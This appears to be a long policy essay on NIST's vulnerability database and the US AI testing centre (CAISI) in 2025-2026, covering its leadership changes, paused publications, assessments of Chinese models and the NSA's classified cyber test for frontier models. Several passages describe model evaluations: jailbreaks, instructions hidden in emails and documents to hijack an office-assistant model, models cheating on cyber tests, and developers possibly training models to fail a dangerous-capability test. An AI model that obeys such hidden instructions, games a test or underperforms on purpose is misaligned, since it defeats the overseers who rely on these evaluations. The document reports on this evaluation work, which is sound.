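Another part of the request would affect how outsiders check NIST's work. It would forbid spending federal money on journal subscriptions, or on publishing research unless a law requires publication or an agency approves it in advance. The administration says the public now pays three times, for the research, its publication and access to it, which is a common and fair complaint about academic publishers. NIST could still put reports on its own website, but the approval rule would give officials a chance to delay an unwelcome finding.

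### The vulnerability database

NIST's National Vulnerability Database had run short of capacity a year before the dismissals. The database is a free catalogue of software security flaws, and thousands of companies use it to decide what to repair first. Other organisations find the flaws and give each one an ID number. NIST's analysts then add a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of weakness, and the affected products in a form computers can read.

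Suppose somebody reports a flaw in version 4.2 of a file-transfer program. Once NIST has added the product's standard name and a severity score of 9.8 to the flaw's database entry, a hospital's security software can match the entry against its list of installed programs and flag an urgent repair. Without these additions, the software may not connect the entry to the hospital's computers. Somebody then has to read the description, and a small organisation may have nobody to do it.

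In February 2024 NIST almost stopped adding this information. By late May nearly 12,000 new flaws still lacked it, over 90% of those received since the slowdown began, according to the security company VulnCheck. The backlog passed 18,000 in September. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. Much less money was involved than the Bureau lost in 1953, but a service with few spare resources can fail when even a minor sponsor withdraws.

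NIST hired a contractor to help clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but missed that target. In March 2025 it reported that it was working at its old speed but still falling behind, because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024. The number of flaws published worldwide had grown from about 18,000 in 2020 to about 40,000 in 2024, so NIST's old budget would no longer have been enough to provide the old level of service. In April 2025 NIST stopped giving priority to flaws published before 2018.

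A year later NIST gave up trying to analyse every flaw. It now concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in software that is especially critical or that the federal government uses. It still lists the others but does not schedule them for analysis, and it has moved most of the old backlog into this unscheduled group. This is a sensible way to use a limited staff, since attackers never exploit most flaws.

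NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation reporting a flaw had supplied one. That organisation is often the company that made the software, and it may prefer a low score. Many companies score their own flaws honestly, but users no longer routinely get a second score from an agency that doesn't sell the software.

Security specialists asked Congress to support the database in 2024, but users also looked for substitutes. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency began adding some of the missing information that May, private companies sold their own versions, and the European Union opened a database in 2025. These substitutes made the failure less dangerous, especially for organisations that could afford a commercial service, but they also gave some of NIST's most influential users less reason to defend its budget.

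## The US AI testing centre from 2023 to 2026

The AI testing centre was one of the newest and smallest parts of NIST when the 2025 cuts began, and no law required it to exist. It survived, but a few senior officials could easily change what it did. In 2026 the administration dropped one director within days, lost another after three months, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, and planned to bring three of its leaders into the White House. The centre kept testing throughout and continued some of its publishing.

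### An institute without a statute

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Because Congress passed no law setting out the institute's tasks, the department could move quickly, but a later Secretary of Commerce could also rename the institute, replace its head or rewrite its mission without asking Congress.

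Elizabeth Kelly led the institute in 2024. Her staff drafted voluntary guidance to help developers limit misuse of their models, and companies commented through groups such as the Software & Information Industry Association, which sent Kelly its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). NIST also launched a consortium of about 200 industry partners. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed that year to let the institute test their models before release, and the institute ran some of the first tests with UK AISI. Kelly left early in 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office and repealed Biden's order on AI.

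### Two changes of name

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a week before the announcement he told an awards ceremony that developers wanted somewhere to have a model checked, but "we're not going to regulate it".

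NIST's published mandate for the centre combines measurement with advocacy for American interests. The centre tests American and foreign models for dangerous abilities, looks for backdoors in foreign ones, and studies how widely people are adopting them. The centre, which also compares Chinese models with American ones, is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

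Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) describes the same core mission continuing under a new name. The centre later kept testing, which supports MacKenzie's view, but its choice of which results to publish supports Carvao's. NIST's consortium also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, and The National reported that it would now focus on innovation and adoption.

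The centre's second name change, to CAISSI, followed Trump's order of 29 September 2026 on replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's promise. Trump argued that the word "artificial" was inaccurate (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort to improve the industry's image. The change had little to do with the centre itself, and its tasks stayed much the same.

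### Five developers and a small budget

In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that these allowed tests before and after a model's release, and that the government had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's directives. The same month, the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people who knew the centre's work said the testing continued.

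The centre gets $10 million or $11 million a year from Congress, depending on the source. Transformer put the centre's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

The British institute's advantage also seems to show in companies' safety reports. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. The American testers may have reported some privately, but outsiders can't tell.

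It is also unclear how much the centre's results influence the government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Mythos and Fable offline. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders, and that the centre's findings had little effect on it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes part of that struggle. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. The centre's director was holding technical meetings in Washington at the time.

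Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* gives the centre a larger role, reporting that the White House had made the centre's work a key means of deciding which models represent a real jump in capability. These accounts are compatible, because officials can rely on a laboratory's measurements without giving it any say in what to do about them. A measurement body should normally work this way. But when the measurements are unpublished, outsiders cannot see whether officials followed them.

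### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, then chose somebody else. Mitchell reported that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities at the time, but Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that the administration had ousted him four days into the job.

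A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer attributed the reversal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. It would have been legitimate to worry about a recent Anthropic employee judging the models of Anthropic and its rivals, but the department did not give this as its reason and could have kept Burns out of those decisions.

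The department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had also worked on defence research in the White House and the Navy. On 20 July, three months after his appointment, the department confirmed that he was resigning. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April the department had called Fall "the next Director", and its statement, as Mitchell quotes it, did not mention a time limit. Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted Fall as well, but the public evidence for this is weaker than in Burns's case.

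Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, had not done so by 8 November. The centre kept some experienced people through these changes. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, was still its head of AI safety in July. But Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and an acting head is poorly placed to resist instructions from the White House.

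### The instruction of June 2026

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate, classified testing process. The instruction came amid fears that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda.

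A report on an unreleased model might reveal a weakness before the developer has fixed it. This is a reasonable argument for delaying the report or removing details, as security researchers routinely do, but it does not justify withholding every score.

Two members of Congress from different parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he valued the centre partly for helping the US compete with China, since its reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna wrote to Lutnick to ask for the specific reasons for the publishing ban and the leadership changes.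 OpenAI, which the centre tests, had also called for a stronger centre shortly before the news broke.

### What stopped and what did not

The centre continued to publish some research after the news of the pause, so the Associated Press's reporting by November that it had stopped was too broad. The centre completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to the summary page (CAISI, 2026), less than six weeks after the news of the pause. An assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed on 23 July, and one of GLM-5.3 came out after that model's release in August. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes later guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and the November draft on measuring uplift.

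| Type of publication | Before June 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek models in 2025 and 2026 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Results on Chinese censorship or propaganda | In the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation | Absent from the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments |
| Reports devoted to one American model | Joint testing with UK AISI in 2024 | None listed |
| American models' scores, for comparison | Yes | Yes |
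| Guidance on testing methods | Yes | Yes |

The main gap is in reports devoted to American models. NIST lists none since the end of 2024, so the centre had apparently stopped issuing them well before the June instruction, or had never issued them regularly. The instruction still mattered because the centre had just extended its agreements to five developers and had more to report.

The other gap concerns political content. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed censorship among the problems it found in 2025. In its AI Action Plan that year, the administration told the centre to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained that these results had disappeared from recent assessments, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on them. It is unclear whether the centre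 stopped running the tests or only stopped publishing the results.

The order in which publication resumed does not fit the security argument very well. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can fix a weakness after someone reports it, but nobody can recall GLM-5.2, because Z.ai has released its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Yet the centre published the finding that GLM-5.2 would help build tools for cyberattacks. The administration may have worried more about disclosing American companies' confidential information, or about overlap with the classified tests, but it has not publicly explained the distinction.

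### How the centre tested GLM-5.2

The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes the work in 21 pages. The centre downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers that it controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better version. It tested a compressed copy, which needs less memory, because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its own customers. To check the set-up, staff first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

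The centre then gave the model nine capability tests. These are the results for five of them, in per cent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attack flaws in the Chrome browser's code | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair real software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
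| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve hard school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All four models score near the maximum on the last two tests. PortBench, which the centre wrote and keeps private, is more informative. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the centre found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a test of its own that it described as uncontaminated, presumably PortBench.

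The centre combined the tests using item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who have sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. On the centre's scale, a rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance.

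By this measure GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, putting it roughly six months behind. On cyber tasks it roughly matched Opus 4.6 from February. The centre's previous assessment had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These single figures look more exact than they are, because they depend on which tests the centre includes and how the uncertainties in those tests add up.

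The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

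In another test, the centre hid hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read while acting as an office assistant. None of 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. The centre's own automated attacks were more successful, but GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than the other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It did not resist them for as long as the American models did.

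A careless reader could misread the capability scores, because the centre tested the American models without the outer filters that ordinary customers get. A weaker model that never refuses may be more useful to someone who wants help with an attack than a stronger model that refuses.

### The suspicion of trade policy

The Commerce Department promotes American business and administers export controls, so it benefits if foreign buyers believe that Chinese models are inferior. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the assessments serve trade policy. Every full assessment of a single model that the centre has published under its post-2025 names seems to concern a Chinese one, which supports this suspicion. The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation compared cost and market adoption as well as security, and Budd openly valued the reports as warnings against Chinese products. Lutnick used the Kimi K3 results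 to declare that the United States was still ahead.

The GLM-5.2 report does not read like propaganda. It says the model was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at release and that it resisted hijacking well. For the mathematics tests, the centre used a special prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's scores by 5–10%. It could have left the prompt out if it had wanted to make Z.ai look bad. Outsiders can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, although they cannot check PortBench or the private safeguard tests. If trade policy had determined the report's contents, the centre would probably have kept the results on censorship.

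The Kimi K3 assessment has the further advantage that a second government took part. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the two bodies ran within a week of the model's release. They gave the model ten attempts at a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack once. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

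The two bodies called these results preliminary and said their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rested on ExploitBench alone. They scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on that test, whereas the American centre had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. The difference is small and does not change the ranking, but it shows how much a score can vary between two runs of the same test. Lutnick was right that Kimi K3 was behind, but the assessment also found that the model, which was due for free download within days, could at least occasionally break into a small, poorly defended network by itself.

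The measurements therefore seem sound, and the stronger objection is to what the centre doesn't publish. A buyer can read 21 pages on how GLM-5.2 responds to jailbreaks but has no comparable report on an American model that the centre tested before release. If the centre also published reports like this on the American models, it would be much harder to accuse it of working for American companies.

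### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men in about April to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run the centre when he and others told it to stop publishing, and the October plan would have made an existing arrangement more formal.

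The Associated Press story in November described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story did not establish whether the three officials had moved, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

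Critics quoted by ABC News feared that political staff might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But an informal reporting line makes interference harder to detect, because it may leave no written order for Congress or a journalist to request. When the Commerce Department banned information about battery additives in 1953, senators could at least identify and question the officials responsible.

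There are serious arguments for the arrangement. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. This is plausible because the people with the test results apparently had little influence during the confusion over Mythos and Fable. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. The money is less certain because Congress decides the centre's funding, although a bill to write the centre into law would also raise its budget.

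A government AI testing institute can be close to political leaders and still publish its findings, as UK AISI has done. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has continued to publish detailed results, including embarrassing ones about its own tests. In the US, the same people now appear to control both the centre's access to the White House and its permission to publish, so its staff risk losing one if they press too hard for the other.

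## The NSA's classified test for frontier models

Officials told the AI testing centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order followed the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos model was extremely good at finding flaws in software. It sets up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and leaves the main decision to the director of the NSA. For models with strong hacking abilities, this roughly reverses the roles set by the Computer Security Act of 1987, under which the Bureau made decisions with advice from the NSA.

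### Who builds the test and who decides

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three officials 60 days to create the test and an accompanying voluntary programme. They were the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of Defense (whom the order calls the Secretary of War), acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult several others, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director.

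The test measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting a second list of officials, which includes no one from NIST or the Commerce Department. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the director chooses the threshold, decides which models reach it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both.

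| Task | Who is responsible | NIST's position |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the test | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | Not named |
| Design the voluntary programme | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, after consulting the NSA and others | Not named |

NIST may do more than this in practice, because the order also directs the three officials to coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not make clear who should do technical work such as developing the test, and that it relies on existing funds. But the order gives NIST no right to be heard when the NSA decides about a particular model.

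The voluntary programme lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building will count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although news reports often described them as the period before public release. If partners got the model two weeks before the public, the government could have it 44 days before the public did.

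An earlier draft asked for 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony because he feared it would make the United States lose its lead over China. Companies can refuse to provide early access, but as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said of the NSA's judgement, "You can't decline the label." Developers may not even learn how their models did, since the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

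The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licence this way, because the order cited no statute that would allow one. But the clause limits only that section, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

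### The export controls of June 2026

The department used that power on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the grounds were concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the result as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). It presumably could not quickly tell which users were foreign. The models returned on 1 July.

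On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. The company did not want this kind of government access to become "the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration approved a wider launch by 8 July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to licensing, because a company that has watched the government take a rival's best product off the market will not feel free to refuse a request. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion, and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

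Conner calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's promise. Strictly speaking, they did not contradict it, because the department acted under a different law. Conner's practical point is still convincing, since companies care more about whether the government can stop a release than about which law it uses. The two cases in June reveal little about the NSA's test, which was not due until August, but they do show that officials were willing to hold back models before they had a standard for doing so.

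The motive is also disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration acted less out of fear of the model than to punish Anthropic for trying to limit military uses of its technology. Conner accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. An ordinary licence would make the dispute easier to settle, because the company would know the criteria in advance and could challenge a refusal in court.

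The practice seems to have continued. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". It does not name the models or say why officials rejected them.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. The White House then decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

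Sources who described the document to Axios said it defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. It excluded open models, which nobody can recall after release. This divides the work oddly, with the NSA secretly testing closed models, which are mostly American, while NIST's centre publishes assessments of open Chinese ones.

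The order requires a classified test but does not require a secret framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that the order does not require officials to publish the framework either. The security argument for secrecy is much weaker for the framework than for the test, because a list of attack tasks might help a hacker, but it is hard to see how the rules for choosing trusted partners would.

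In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It sued on 1 September to enforce the request, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) names as defendants two White House offices, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but by early November the National Cyber Director's office had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

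Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, wrote in October that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models and so be unable to check American results before a launch.

### The case for the NSA

NIST's centre and UK AISI have both tested models by attacking systems with them, so VandeHei exaggerates in writing that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models this way. But the simulated network they used for Kimi K3 was an easy target, and the centre has little money to build harder ones. The NSA employs people who break into well-defended networks for a living, which helps it judge whether a model could do the same. It may also recognise a dangerous technique that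 civilian testers have never seen, as it did with differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s.

The NSA has good reasons to keep the questions secret. Anyone who reads a task that asks a model to exploit a certain flaw learns that the flaw is worth exploiting. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the arrangement but accepts that classifying the test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

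Keeping the tasks secret also makes it much harder for developers to game the test. They might want a low score, because a model that reaches the threshold attracts government attention and perhaps a delay. If the tasks were published, a company could train its model to fail them while leaving its general hacking ability intact.

A Semafor columnist offered the more modest defence that the government had little to hide yet because it was still working out how to evaluate these models. This is plausible for August, but it would be a poor reason to let officials hold back a company's product.

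### The case against

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same agency sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch errors. When NIST's centre found that it had counted cheating as success in some cyber tests, it published the mistake so other testers could look for the same one. If the NSA made such a mistake, it might mislabel a model without anyone outside finding out.

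Even a test without mistakes can give an uncertain result near the threshold. Suppose the NSA used 200 tasks and labelled any model that solved at least 60% of them. A model that solved 124, or 62%, would get the label. But its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be between 55% and 69%, so it might well have avoided the label on a different set of 200. The NSA could publish the number of tasks and its method for handling borderline cases without revealing any of the tasks, much as NIST does with its face recognition tests.

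Hickok also points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to Congress's auditor, which warned in 1989 that NIST was giving the NSA too much authority. Hickok would have preferred a public standard built on the testing centre's existing work with developers. That would have needed new terms, because NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public results either, according to the Congressional Research Service.

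The NSA is also likely to want to use some of the models it tests, because the abilities it is judging are useful for its own work. It breaks into foreign systems, and a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws would help it do so. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

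This could bias the results in either direction. The agency might label too many models as dangerous to get early access to them, or it might play down an ability it wanted to keep to itself. The order requires suitable limits on how the government uses models it receives early, but any such limits are in the unpublished framework. There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused its access, but foreign governments may suspect it anyway, and after Dual_EC they have some reason to. Hickok expects very few of them to accept the NSA's certification.

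### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's influence soon spread from testing models to the research that companies do with them. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and NIST's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

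A Reuters report, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said Google had also paused. Its anonymous sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei wrote at about the same time that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that they would not publish their methods. Both planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, several years early. The statement did not mention a pause, and it defended the research on the grounds that cryptographic systems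 "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

Outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two official notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described the weaknesses as "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. Both assessments could be true if attacks are possible but still very expensive.

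The NSA is also considering longer-lasting rules, according to Reuters. People in the AI industry might need American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA's early access would resemble the review that NIST's new security techniques had to pass under the 1989 memorandum, but it would apply to private companies. The results would go first to the NSA, even though NIST issues the encryption standards they might undermine.

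OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions because code-breaking was a "huge national security issue". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research instead.

Delaying disclosure briefly while people repair a particular weakness is normal practice, and the NSA warned the public on 2 December, sooner than the companies expected. A permanent secrecy rule is harder to defend. The NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about sixteen years, but few people outside intelligence agencies were studying ciphers when they started. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones, so such a secret may now last months. Requiring clearances would also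 exclude many foreign cryptographers. Two Belgians designed AES, and researchers in Belgium broke SIKE before NIST could standardise it.

### How far the encryption cases apply

| Case | What the NSA did | Who issued the result | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Pushed for a shorter key and helped with the tables | The Bureau | The whole cipher, but not the reasons for its design |
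| Clipper | Designed the cipher and the escrow system | The Commerce Department, through NIST | The chip, but not the cipher |
| Dual_EC | Designed the generator and chose its points | NIST | The whole algorithm, but not where the points came from |
| Frontier-model test | Helps to build the test and decides which models are covered | The NSA | Neither the test nor the results |

The new arrangement is the most secret of the four. Gjøsteen could measure the bias in Dual_EC because NIST had published the algorithm, and Blaze could defeat Clipper's escrow because he had a chip. Outsiders can't do this with a test they have never seen. Secrecy could also hurt the NSA, as it did over the DES tables, because even if the agency has chosen a sensible threshold, it will find that hard to prove.

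The comparison with DES and Dual_EC fails in an important respect, because here the NSA is grading other people's products, not designing something they must adopt. DES and Dual_EC were built into equipment that people used for years, and whoever held Dual_EC's secret number could read messages protected by equipment that used it. A test score doesn't give the NSA a way into anyone's computer. A wrong label affects a single model, which its developer will probably replace within months.

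NIST should also suffer less damage to its reputation than it did in the encryption cases if the new test turns out to be biased, because the NSA's role has been public from the start. In the earlier cases, NIST put its own name to the NSA's work or advice, and its reputation suffered when people discovered the NSA's involvement.

Developers of frontier models are better placed than the users of Dual_EC were, because they know their own products and can run their own cyber tests. A developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake could say so publicly, but it may not know its score or the threshold, and it will hesitate to criticise officials who can delay its next release.

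Other testers can check the NSA's decision only after a model is released. They can discover that a model the NSA cleared is dangerous once it is on sale, but they cannot show that a model it held back is safe, because they do not have it.

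## Proposals for protecting AI evaluators

Critics of the NSA's secret test and of the pause in the testing centre's public reports disagree about the remedy. Some want Congress to strengthen the centre, some would keep frontier testing away from NIST, and others would rely on private evaluators. Each plan must also specify who pays the testers, who can dismiss them and who decides what they publish.

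### Writing the centre into law

Congress has still not established the centre by law. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that Congress should make the centre permanent and give it enough money to pay nonpartisan experts well. The centre had recently published tests of two American models. In one, its staff used publicly available jailbreaks to get past the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

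Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, tried to establish and fund the centre through a spending bill in 2024, and in February 2025 he promised to try again. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have the centre license private evaluators. Trahan also co-sponsored the FRONTIER AI Act, which reached the House in July and would have the centre develop evaluation methods and standards. She told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

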